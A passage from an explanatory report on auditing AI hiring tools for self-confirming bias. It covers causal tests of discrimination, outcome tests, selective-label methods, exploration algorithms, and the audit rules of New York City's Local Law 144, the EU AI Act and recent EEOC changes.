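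*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found instead that most models favoured women, but differences between the studies may explain this. It changed only the names and measured who got a phone screen, while Keita and colleagues measured salary estimates, using mostly different models. A model that favours women in one task may favour men in another, so an auditor should test the decision the employer uses the model for.

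### Whether one attribute can change alone

If a recruiter reads "people manager" differently from "technical lead", it is debatable whether the recruiter is responding to sex or to a qualification. Some philosophers and legal scholars think this problem affects even the simplest name test. The dispute also matters outside field experiments because, as *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) points out, US law and some standards of algorithmic fairness use the same causal idea of discrimination.

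In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that no experiment can change race and keep everything else the same. Race, on this account, is a social category created by a history that includes slavery and segregation, and this history affects what other facts about a person mean. Kohler-Hausmann therefore rejects the usual view that race works like a treatment in a medical trial, which researchers can give to one of two otherwise identical people.

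Suppose two résumés list a high school diploma. An employer who knows that American cities have often neglected schools in Black neighbourhoods may assume that the Black applicant's diploma is worth less. The researcher could give that applicant a diploma from a well-known, mostly white school, but the employer might then make other assumptions. In Kohler-Hausmann's view, there is no race-neutral way to present the qualification, so two résumés with the same words do not describe the same applicant.

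Kohler-Hausmann still considers these experiments valuable evidence of discrimination. But people find them persuasive because they share the moral judgment that the two applicants deserve the same treatment, not because the experiments isolate the effect of race.

In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) defends the causal interpretation. Race can affect hiring in at least two ways. Earlier discrimination may have prevented an applicant from gaining qualifications, or the employer may react to the applicant's race. Changing the name on a résumé doesn't change the qualifications, so it tests for the second. The researcher has to change only a signal of race, not anyone's race, and can do so even if race is a social category. Weinberger acknowledges that discrimination through indirect proxies is harder to analyse.

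Others have similarly defended the experiments by saying that they change an employer's perception of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, object that this perception often includes beliefs about other things, such as a person's income. A researcher who makes two applicants' incomes identical may therefore remove part of what the employer would normally perceive. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend their assumptions about what race involves and which applicants deserve equal treatment, but they don't think such tests are impossible or misguided.

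Weinberger's reply seems sufficient when the question is only whether software responds to a name, since the auditor can change the name and see whether the output changes. Kohler-Hausmann's objection matters more when the auditor has to decide what else to change. In the running example, membership of the women's society has no bearing on ability, so the auditor can delete it. But a real society might give its members experience of leading a team, and deleting the entry would then remove a qualification as well as a signal of sex. Replacing it with a similar role in a mixed society would be a fairer comparison. Similarly, an auditor of Amazon's tool could have changed "women's chess club captain" to "chess club captain" instead of deleting the phrase.

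## Finding out how rejected applicants would have performed

A matched-application test can show that a model applies different standards to men and women, but not which standard is right. The right standard depends on how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, which the employer has never seen. An auditor can estimate this from existing records by making assumptions about the missing outcomes. Selecting some applicants the model would reject and seeing how they do costs more but requires fewer assumptions.

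### Comparing recruits' performance

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which uses data only on accepted applicants. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains the test with an example from lending. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally reliable minority applicants.

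In the running example, all 200 hired women are strong performers, compared with 200 of the 400 hired men. This difference suggests, correctly, that the recruiters set a higher bar for women. An auditor can therefore use the same figures that would cause bias reversal if a vendor trained a model on them.

The test needs a fair measure on which recruits differ. Counting failures would not help here, because none of the recruits failed. Managers who underrate women could also hide the evidence by giving them too few "strong" ratings.

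### Why averages can mislead

Recruits' average performance depends on the bar they had to clear and on how far above it they are. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, imagine a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In one group 71% of borrowers repay, and in the other 64% do, because more of the first group's applicants are well above the bar. The outcome test, which compares these repayment rates, would wrongly suggest that the bank demands more of the first group. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a paper about LinkedIn, makes the same point about hiring. It changes only the candidates' qualifications while keeping the employer's standards fixed, and the average outcomes change.

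A better comparison is between the least qualified people selected from each group. At the bank, the least reliable borrower in either group has a 50% chance of repaying, so both groups met the same standard. In the running example, the least qualified man hired is adequate but the least qualified woman hired is strong, so women had to meet a higher standard.

Auditors seldom know which recruits were borderline, and they can't always work it out from the averages. Simoiu and colleagues show this with two invented scenarios in which police search drivers who seem likely enough to be carrying contraband, so a lower bar means harsher treatment.

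| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers searched | 71% | 64% |
| Searches that find contraband | 39% | 44% |
| Bar for a search, first scenario | 30% | 35% |
| Bar for a search, second scenario | 30% | 25% |

The police treat group A more harshly in the first scenario and group B more harshly in the second, but the search records look the same. In the second scenario, innocent and guilty drivers are easier to tell apart in group B, so the police can rule out more of its drivers, and the ones they search are more often guilty.

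Gaebler and Goel prove that selection rates and success rates together are enough to show that one group faced a higher bar, if the groups meet a condition. As applicants' chance of success increases, the proportion who are women must either never fall or never rise. If this condition holds, and the employer selects women less often than men but the selected women succeed more often than the selected men, women must have faced a higher bar.

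Suppose women's bar was no higher than men's. Under the condition, one group is at least as strong as the other at every point on the scale. If that group is the women, the employer should have selected at least as many women as men, but it selected fewer. If it is the men, the selected men should have done at least as well as the selected women, but they did worse. Both cases contradict what was observed, so women's bar must have been higher.

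The running example meets the condition because women make up half of the applicants at every level of ability. The employer selected 20% of the women and 40% of the men, and the women it selected did better, so the test correctly finds discrimination against women. But the condition can fail when one group is easier to judge. In another of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, whichever group they belong to. It lends to 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and to 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. The combined test would wrongly find discrimination against the second group.

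Data on lending, law school, bail and police searches roughly met the condition, though Gaebler and Goel had to estimate people's chances from incomplete records and did not examine hiring. They also applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people in searches.

Simoiu and colleagues estimate the bars directly with a "threshold test." It assumes a particular mathematical shape for the distribution of each group's chances and a particular way that race and police department combine to affect them. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that the ordinary outcome test could give misleading results in real data. Gaebler and Goel object that the threshold test's results depend on the exact shape assumed, which can't be determined from the data alone.

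### When borderline cases mislead too

Even perfect knowledge of the borderline recruits may not reveal bias. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2023), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, show that comparing these recruits' outcomes across groups can fail if the decision maker also cares about something the auditor does not measure, even if that factor is unrelated to group.

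Suppose recruiters want people who can start at once, so they accept such applicants with an expected performance of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, but require 0.6 from everyone else. They apply this rule equally to men and women, and half of each sex can start at once. Suppose 30 men have an expected performance of 0.4 and 10 have 0.6, while 10 women have 0.4 and 30 have 0.6.

| | Borderline recruits at 0.4 | Borderline recruits at 0.6 | Average |
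|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 15 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Women | 5 | 15 | 0.55 |

The borderline women do better, although the recruiters treated men and women alike. Canay and colleagues show that the comparison is valid if the decision maker applies a single cutoff within each group to the outcome the auditor measures. A model that selects everyone above a fixed score applies a cutoff, and its scores show who was borderline. But the cutoff applies to whatever the model predicts, which may not be the outcome the auditor measures.

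A valid result still doesn't show why the bars differ, because a recruiter who dislikes women and one who sincerely underestimates them could produce the same figures. According to *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, such tests can show that a decision maker is not ranking people by an accurate prediction of the outcome. The test also doesn't show how many capable women the recruiters rejected.

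### What the records alone allow

Without any assumption about the rejected applicants, an auditor can calculate only a range for the share of a group that could do the job:

lowest share = share selected × success rate of those selected

highest share = lowest share + share rejected

The hypothetical employer selected 20% of the women, and all of them did the job adequately. The share of female applicants who could do the job is therefore between 20%, if every rejected woman would have failed, and 100%, if all would have succeeded. For men, the range is 40% to 100%. The true figure is 40% for both, but the records are also consistent with a higher share among men or among women. A vendor that codes rejected applicants as failures assumes the lowest figure in each range.

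Wide ranges can still support firm conclusions about some models. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in selection rates. Their method checks whether another model would be more accurate for both groups without being less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

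Suppose the recruiters had hired 120 of the 200 adequate women, and all 120 did well. If the employer now uses a model that rejects all adequate women, that model is wrong about at least 120 of them. A model that accepted all 200 would be wrong about at most the 80 women the recruiters rejected. It would also close the gap in selection rates without changing any decision about men.

In the original example, the recruiters hired no adequate women, so the records can't rule out that all 200 would have failed. To conclude more, an auditor has to add an assumption or new data.

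### Reweighting similar applicants

Auditors often assume that rejected applicants would have performed like similar applicants the employer hired. Suppose 100 applicants have similar résumés, and the employer hired 20 of them, of whom 10 succeeded. Each of the 20 had a 20% chance of being hired, so the auditor counts each one as five applicants and estimates that 50 of the 100 would have succeeded. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting.

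The method depends on two assumptions. First, the recruiters must not have used information that predicts performance but is missing from the data. If they chose the best 20 after talking to all 100, the estimate of 50 is too high. Second, every kind of applicant must have had some chance of selection, because if no one of a given kind was recruited, the auditor has no one to give extra weight to. Liu and colleagues show that slightly stricter versions of these assumptions allow an auditor to estimate the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness instead of only a range.

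In the running example, the result depends on what "similar" means. If it means the same ability and the same sex, no recruits are similar to the adequate women, so the method can't estimate how those women would have done. If it means only the same ability, the method can use the 200 adequate applicants who were hired, out of 400, to represent the whole group. All 200 succeeded and each counts as two applicants, so the method estimates that all 400 would have succeeded. This estimate is correct, but it is based only on men, so an employer that doubts whether adequate women would do as well as adequate men could reject it.

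De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the second assumption often fails when human decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. They suggest that if experts almost always reject a certain kind of case, they are probably right, so the vendor can record those cases as negative. They tested this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The method may be reasonable for a report that every trained worker would dismiss. In the running example, however, the recruiters agree about the adequate women because they share a bias, so the method would record all 200 as failures. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave shared biases to future work.

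*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies a medical version of the problem, in which hospitals record untested patients as healthy and doctors test some groups less than others. The method first trains a model on tested patients. It then uses the model's predictions as provisional results for untested patients, retrains on everyone and repeats these steps until the predictions settle. It lowers an untested patient's predicted risk more if doctors usually test similar patients, because the decision not to test is then stronger evidence that the patient is healthy. In simulations and a test on hospital sepsis data, this reduced the difference in the model's performance between groups without reducing overall accuracy. The adjustment has no effect for kinds of patients whom doctors never test.

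Filling in missing outcomes can also create a gap between groups or hide one. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* gives a formula for the effect on the measured difference between two groups' shares of able people. For women and men, it is

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ × e₁ − r₀ × e₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the shares of women and men rejected, and e₁ and e₀ are the average errors in the filled-in outcomes. Suppose the hypothetical vendor fills every blank with a zero. A quarter of the 80% of women whom the recruiters rejected were able, so e₁ is −0.25. None of the rejected men were able, so e₀ is 0. The true gap is 0, but the measured gap is 0.8 × (−0.25) = −0.2, which makes women look 20 percentage points less able than men.

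The formula also guarantees that if the measured gap and the term in brackets are each at most 2 percentage points, the true gap is at most 4. Nobody has seen the errors for rejected people, so the paper estimates a limit on them by reweighting people accepted in the past. Its algorithm also encourages the decision maker to accept a wider range of people so that the limit becomes more reliable. In partly simulated tests, the algorithm was about as fair as a system with access to every outcome.

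### Comparing strict and lenient screeners

If an employer assigns applications to screeners at random, an auditor can learn from the differences between them. Each screener receives a similar mix of applicants, but a lenient one selects people whom a strict one would reject. Here is an invented example:

| Screener | Women selected | Selected women who succeed | Successful women per 100 applicants |
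|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% | 90% | 18 |
| Average | 40% | 75% | 30 |
| Lenient | 60% | 60% | 36 |

The average screener selects 20 more women per 100 than the strict one, and 12 more succeed. If the average screener also selects everyone the strict one would, those extra women have a success rate of 60%. The next 20 have a success rate of 30%. The auditor can repeat the calculation for men and then compare the success rates of borderline male and female recruits, as the outcome test requires.

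In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used a related idea to estimate outcomes for everyone. They studied bail decisions in New York City, where judges are assigned almost at random. If one judge released nearly every defendant, the misconduct rate among those released would be close to the rate for all defendants. No judge was that lenient, so the researchers extrapolated from the most lenient ones.

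They found that a conventional algorithm gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Adjusting the algorithm's inputs eliminated the gap and reduced the algorithm's average squared error by 12.1%. Part of the improvement came from correcting for the missing outcomes. But extrapolation becomes less reliable the further the most lenient judge is from releasing everyone. In hiring, a résumé screener who passes 10% of applicants may count as lenient, so the extrapolation would have to cover the other 90%.

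The method would find nothing in the running example, because all the recruiters use the same bars. Suppose instead that one fair-minded recruiter handles a random tenth of the applications. That recruiter sees about 100 women and hires 40, who all do the job adequately, while the others hire 20 of every 100. The comparison shows that, of every 100 women the others screen, they reject at least 20 who could do the job. Once a single model replaces all the recruiters, there are no differences between recruiters to compare, so the employer should keep the old records of who screened each application.

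### Trying some rejected applicants

The employer can also create the missing evidence by exploration, which means selecting some applicants the model is unsure of or would reject. Suppose the hypothetical employer holds a lottery that gives each of the 1,400 rejected applicants a 10% chance of a job, and it hires 80 women and 60 men. A quarter of the rejected women are adequate, so about 20 of the 80 women should succeed, while none of the 60 men will.

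Each of these recruits represents ten rejected applicants, so 20 successes imply that about 200 of the rejected women could do the job. This is reweighting again, but the lottery makes both of its assumptions true, because nobody used hidden information to choose the winners and everyone had a chance of being chosen.

The estimate still depends on luck. The number of successful women would usually be between 13 and 27, so the estimate would usually be between 130 and 270 able women among those rejected. Finding no successful men doesn't prove that no rejected man was able, but if 30 of the 600 had been, a sample of 60 would have missed all of them only about 4% of the time. A smaller lottery is less informative. If each rejected applicant had a 1% chance of being hired, the employer would hire eight women and have about a 10% chance of finding no able woman.

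The lottery is also inefficient, because 120 of the 140 extra recruits can't do the job. If the employer has the ability score, it could instead try 10% of the rejected applicants with adequate scores. It would hire 20 people, all women, and all would succeed. This is much cheaper, but the employer would not discover capable applicants whose scores were wrongly low.

### An algorithm that explores

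Li and colleagues tested a more gradual form of exploration on records from the Fortune 500 company described at the start. The records cover 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. Black and Hispanic applicants submitted 13% of the applications but received fewer than 5% of the jobs.

The researchers built two algorithms to choose whom to interview, and trained both on applicants the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The first is a conventional supervised model, which selects the applicants most likely to get and accept a job offer. The second adds a bonus for uncertainty:

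score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose characteristics are unusual in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 15% with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points, and another has a predicted chance of 10% with an uncertainty of 5 points. The conventional model ranks the first higher. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty, which gives them scores of 18.9 and 19.8, so it ranks the second higher. If applicants like the second do badly, the model's prediction for them goes down. The bonus shrinks as more data come in, whether they do well or badly.

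The researchers then ran both algorithms on applications from 2018 and 2019, adding new outcomes to the training data after every 100 applicants. Each algorithm selected as many people as the recruiters had.

| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic share of interviews | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviews | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Interviews that lead to a hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |

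Both algorithms did much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. But the conventional model more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of interviews, while the exploring model more than doubled it. The exploring model's hiring rate was lower, which may be a short-term effect of selecting applicants whose outcomes were less certain. By the end of the period, the two models' estimated hiring rates were almost identical.

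Nobody used either algorithm to make real decisions, so the hiring rates in the last two columns are estimates. The company had no outcomes for applicants whom an algorithm selected but the recruiters had rejected. Li and colleagues therefore checked the result in three ways, each with a different weakness.

The first check used only interviewed applicants. Those with high scores from either algorithm were much more likely to get the job, while the recruiters' preferences were almost unrelated to who was hired. When the supervised model and a model of the recruiters' preferences disagreed about an applicant, the company hired 17% to 20% of the supervised model's choices and 5% to 8% of the recruiters'. But this check could underestimate the recruiters, who may have been good at eliminating hopeless applicants before the interview.

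The second check reweighted interviewed applicants to represent everyone the algorithms selected, which produced the 32% and 27% in the table. It assumes that recruiters had no useful information beyond the data. This is plausible because they never met applicants and saw mostly standardised information from an online form, although they did know some details that the researchers had simplified, such as which university an applicant had attended. The method also requires that everyone the algorithms chose had some chance of being interviewed, and the estimated chances were all above zero.

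The third check used the company's random assignment of applications to screeners. If screeners were using hidden information well, the few applicants whom strict screeners passed should have done better than the many whom lenient screeners passed. They did not, which supports the assumption behind the second check. Among borderline applicants, who got an interview only if they were assigned a lenient screener, those with high scores from either algorithm were more likely to get the job. Those with high scores from the exploring model were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while those with high scores from the supervised model were less likely to be.

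The study also limited how much the algorithms could learn. If the exploring model selected 50 theatre graduates but the recruiters had interviewed only five of them, the researchers could add only those five outcomes to its training data. They saw little sign of learning over the 16 months, so they simulated a steady improvement in one group's hiring prospects. When that group was Black applicants, the exploring model began selecting them much sooner than the supervised model did. When the researchers simulated a decline in a minority group's prospects, the exploring model sharply reduced the number of applicants it selected from that group.

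### When interviewers share the bias

The study's main limit is its label, which counts applicants as successful if they get and accept an offer. The company's own interviewers and managers therefore decide who counts as a success. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions may be biased and that their measure reflects the company's own preferences. They had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data. Among the few recruits with ratings or promotion records, those the algorithms scored higher tended to do somewhat better, but the evidence is weak.

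Exploration works against self-confirming bias only if the outcome comes from a source that doesn't share the bias, such as a fair measure of work on the job. Suppose the hypothetical employer gives its 80 women and 60 men interviews instead of jobs, and the interviewers, who have the same bias as the recruiters, turn down all 80 women, including the 20 who could do the job. If the label is "hired", the employer now has 80 new records that seem to confirm the model was right.

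In Li and colleagues' study, applicants chosen by the exploring model were hired at a high rate, which suggests that the interviewers were willing to hire many applicants whom the screeners would have rejected. The study is good evidence of mistakes at the screening stage, but it can't show whether the interviewers also rejected good applicants.

### Telling applicants what to change

Chien and colleagues compare random selection with recourse, which means telling rejected applicants what they could change to be accepted. For example, an employer could promise to accept a rejected applicant if she completes a particular course. If she does so and gets the job, the employer can see how someone it had rejected performs.

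Recourse works well when the change affects how the person will perform. A course that teaches relevant skills improves both the applicant's score and their work. Adding a fashionable keyword to a résumé affects only the score, so the applicant can pass without improving. Chien and colleagues conclude from their experiments that recourse is the better remedy if the features cause the outcome, because it directs the new data collection. If the causes are unknown, they recommend combining recourse with random selection.

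In the running example, an adequate woman can get the model to accept her by becoming a strong applicant or by deleting the women's society from her résumé. If she becomes a strong applicant, the employer would learn from her success only that strong women do well, which it already knows. Deleting the society looks like gaming because it doesn't change her ability, but it leads the model to make the right decision. If the employer keeps only the edited résumé, her success becomes another record of an adequate applicant without the entry, and the retrained model will still reject women who have it. The employer would need to keep the original résumé to learn from her.

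The advice given to rejected applicants may be more useful to an auditor than the new data. If capable women are advised to remove a women's society from their CVs, the auditor has found a proxy for gender without hiring anyone. Retraining the model can make the advice out of date before an applicant has acted on it, so a promise to accept her if she follows it should hold even if the model changes.

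### Costs and fairness

How much an employer loses by exploring depends partly on whether it adds places or takes them from other applicants. If the hypothetical employer has only 600 jobs and gives 140 of them to lottery winners, it must reject 140 people who could do the work, and only about 20 of the lottery winners can. Interviews, practical tests and short paid trials cost less than permanent hires, but they are less direct evidence of how someone would perform. A small employer may not be able to afford enough trials to learn much in a year, but its vendor could combine results from several clients if the jobs are similar.

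The benefit comes later, once the retrained model predicts that adequate women will succeed. The employer can then choose from 800 able applicants a year instead of 600. Exploration therefore makes most sense for an employer that repeatedly fills the same kind of job. Li and colleagues also cite earlier research in which temporary affirmative action led to lasting gains in minority representation, perhaps because employers learned from the people they hired.

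Random selection can harm the people it is supposed to help. Chien and colleagues warn that it may be unethical in hiring, lending and medical screening, because those selected may face insecure work, damaged credit or unnecessary tests. In the running example, three-quarters of the women and all of the men chosen by lottery will fail. Someone who leaves a secure job to take part could end up worse off. An employer could reduce the harm by explaining the risk, paying for the trial and keeping failures off the person's record. The lottery also leaves about 180 of the 200 adequate women without a job that year, although they are as capable as the men the employer hired.

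The law may restrict which applicants an employer can favour. A trial reserved for women would select people by sex, whereas a lottery open to every rejected applicant would not. Li and colleagues' main exploring model used race, ethnicity and gender, which could expose an employer to a claim that it treated applicants differently because of those characteristics. When the researchers removed them, the estimated hiring rate fell only slightly. The Black and Hispanic share of interviews fell from 24% to 14%, still higher than when recruiters chose. Asian applicants' share rose from 43% to 63%, because the model no longer had data showing that they belonged to the largest group, and their less common education and work histories made them appear more unusual.

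Li and colleagues also tested a quota that made the supervised model's choices match the mix of applicants. With the quota, the model's estimated hiring rate was about 10%, compared with 27% for the exploring model. They attribute the lower rate to the timing of applications. The quota applied to each batch of 100 applicants, so the model had to select roughly one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, even if the batch had several strong ones or none.

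Arnold and colleagues describe an unresolved conflict in American law over corrections like theirs. A conventional algorithm may be unlawful if it gives different average scores to Black and white people who would behave the same way. Their correction removes that difference, but it uses race to do so, which may also be unlawful.

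## What legally required audits cover

Few laws require employers to run the checks described so far. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly comparison of selection rates. The European Union's AI Act will require vendors of hiring software to examine their training data for bias starting in December 2027. US federal law does not require an audit, but rejected applicants can sue over the software's effects.

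### What Local Law 144 makes an auditor calculate

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, applies to software that scores or classifies candidates for a job or promotion. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool.

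If the tool selects or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the overall median and uses those shares to calculate the impact ratios. The groups are the sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, such as Black women. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

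The required calculation would flag the model in the running example, which the vendor's accuracy test did not. The table compares this calculation with other checks an auditor could make.

| Check | Required by Local Law 144? | Result in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates by sex | Yes | Impact ratio of 0.5 |
| Blind reassessment of rejected applicants | No | A quarter of the rejected women could do the job |
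| Matched applications that differ in the society entry | No | 400 of 2,000 decisions change |
| Trial jobs for a random 10% of rejected applicants | No | About 20 of the 80 women succeed |

The ratio alone can't show whether the gap comes from bias or from a real difference in ability, and the law doesn't require the auditor to find out. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish the figure and keep using the model. Other discrimination laws would still apply.

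For tools that give scores, a comparison at the median may be a poor guide to the employer's decisions. In the earlier bell curves, the women's average score is a fifth of a standard deviation below the men's. About 54% of the men and 46% of the women score above the median, so the published ratio is 0.85. If the employer interviews only people above a cutoff that 10% of the men pass, about 6.9% of the women pass it, and the ratio falls to 0.69.

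A published ratio may also combine many jobs. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance does not distinguish between a ratio for one position and a ratio for many. The guidance's worked example appears to merge applicants to different positions and even different employers. This kind of pooling hid most of the gaps in the pymetrics data. The city also lets employers that have contributed their own data, or have never used the tool, rely on an audit that includes other employers' data. Readers of a published audit should therefore check whose applicants the figures describe.

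An auditor may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The audit reports only the total number of people whose sex or race is unknown. If an employer has too few real applicants for a meaningful audit, the auditor may use test data but must explain where it came from. A test set of only strong applicants would give the hypothetical model an impact ratio of 1, because the model accepts every strong man and woman.

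*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules leave much else to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool and how to interpret the evidence. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe the law's requirements as a minimum set of tests in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They work for Eticas.ai, which has developed software to help employers comply.

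### Whether employers comply

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Most of the other employers may not have broken any rules, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers them. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

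An employer can therefore say that its recruiters treat the model's recommendation as one factor among several, and publish nothing. That may honestly describe its policy, but participants in Wilson and colleagues' screening experiment closely followed biased recommendations they were free to ignore.

Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by this measure, but employers with worse results may also have stopped using their tools or concluded that the law did not apply. Published audits may therefore omit the worst results, much as an employer's performance records omit the applicants it rejected.

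In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found 17 potential violations among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. The department had received only two complaints, and only three of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right office.

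DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the audit's description of enforcement as "ineffective". According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Complaints can't solve this problem, since applicants who don't know software screened them have no reason to complain.

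The Comptroller checked the department's work and did not test hiring tools for bias, so the 17 potential violations are not evidence of how fair the tools were. The city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated tools affect employees. Better enforcement would produce more audits but would not change the calculations in them.

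### Training data under the EU AI Act

The AI Act comes closer to addressing the causes of self-confirming bias. It classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and Article 10 sets rules for the data used to train, validate and test such systems. Vendors must check the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them, and identify gaps in the data. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure.

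The hypothetical vendor would have to explain what the label "hired" stands for. If its answer is "able to do the job", it would have reason to check whether the recruiters' decisions measure that well. The lack of performance records for 1,400 applicants is also an obvious gap.

But Article 10 does not prescribe a test. A vendor could compare error rates measured against the recruiters' decisions and find no bias. The article also requires data to be as free of errors as possible, though what counts as an error in a label is open to argument. The "hired" column accurately records whom the recruiters hired, but 200 of its entries are wrong as a record of who could do the job. Counting those 200 as errors fits the article better, because the requirement depends on the system's intended purpose, but a vendor has an incentive not to count them.

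Article 15 requires the vendor of a system that continues to learn after its release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This describes a model that retrains itself on its own selections. It less clearly covers a vendor that trains a new version each year and releases it as a separate product. Article 10 would still apply to that version's training data, and it specifically mentions bias in data that earlier outputs have influenced. Neither article requires an employer to try out rejected applicants.

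Vendors of hiring software can generally assess their own compliance with the EU AI Act, whereas New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor. The Act's requirements are more demanding, but the public may see less of what the assessments find. The Act also helps with missing demographic data by allowing vendors to process sensitive information such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.

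Bommasani and colleagues write that these obligations would begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready. Until December 2027, an employer or vendor in the EU still has to obey existing discrimination and data protection law, but it doesn't have to carry out the examination Article 10 describes.

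### The four-fifths rule and Title VII

In the United States, the main federal law on hiring discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It covers disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage, as well as intentional discrimination. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, summarises how such a claim has traditionally worked:

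1. The applicants show that a specific practice caused a significant statistical disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose.
3. The applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

The four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, not from Title VII itself. The guidelines explain how federal agencies would apply the law. On 8 December 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. SHRM reported the next day that the agency had approved a final rule.

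The agency's agenda had projected that the change would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The agenda listed a second, separate action on the guidelines and said that rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret them. One of those agencies, the OPM, which manages the federal civil service, had already removed references to the guidelines from its regulations in July.

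The EEOC has called some of its older rules outdated, inconsistent with later law or needlessly burdensome, according to the law firm Seyfarth. In June 2026, the Justice Department told the EEOC that its guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Knappenberger reports that the department's opinion would limit disparate-impact liability to practices that suggest "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination" and create a presumption that selection procedures are job-related.

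According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders responded that the Supreme Court has enforced both parts of Title VII for many years without finding a conflict. They also argued that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, defends disparate-impact law as a check on software. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that Title VII applies the same test to any screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires.

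The disagreement matters for self-confirming bias because a model can inherit a preference that nobody at the company intended. Under the traditional approach, the hypothetical employer would have to justify a model that selects women half as often as men. A perfect match with past hiring decisions would be weak evidence, because the women dispute those decisions. Under the Justice Department's approach, a rejected woman would have to overcome a presumption that the model is job-related. The penalty on the women's society might be arbitrary enough to overcome that presumption, but she would first have to find out about it.

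The department's opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and neither the opinion nor the EEOC's vote changes the text of Title VII. Applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims, and an auditor can still calculate an impact ratio.

The guidelines also contained lesser-known advice on how an employer could show that a selection procedure was job-related. They warned that supervisors' ratings might be biased and told employers to check performance measures for anything that would unfairly alter one group's scores. This is close to the label check an auditor of a hiring model needs, and the removal of this advice may matter more here than the loss of the 0.8 threshold.

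### The end of workforce reports

The EEOC voted on the same day to stop collecting demographic reports from large employers. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, had reported how many men and women of each racial and ethnic group they employed in ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

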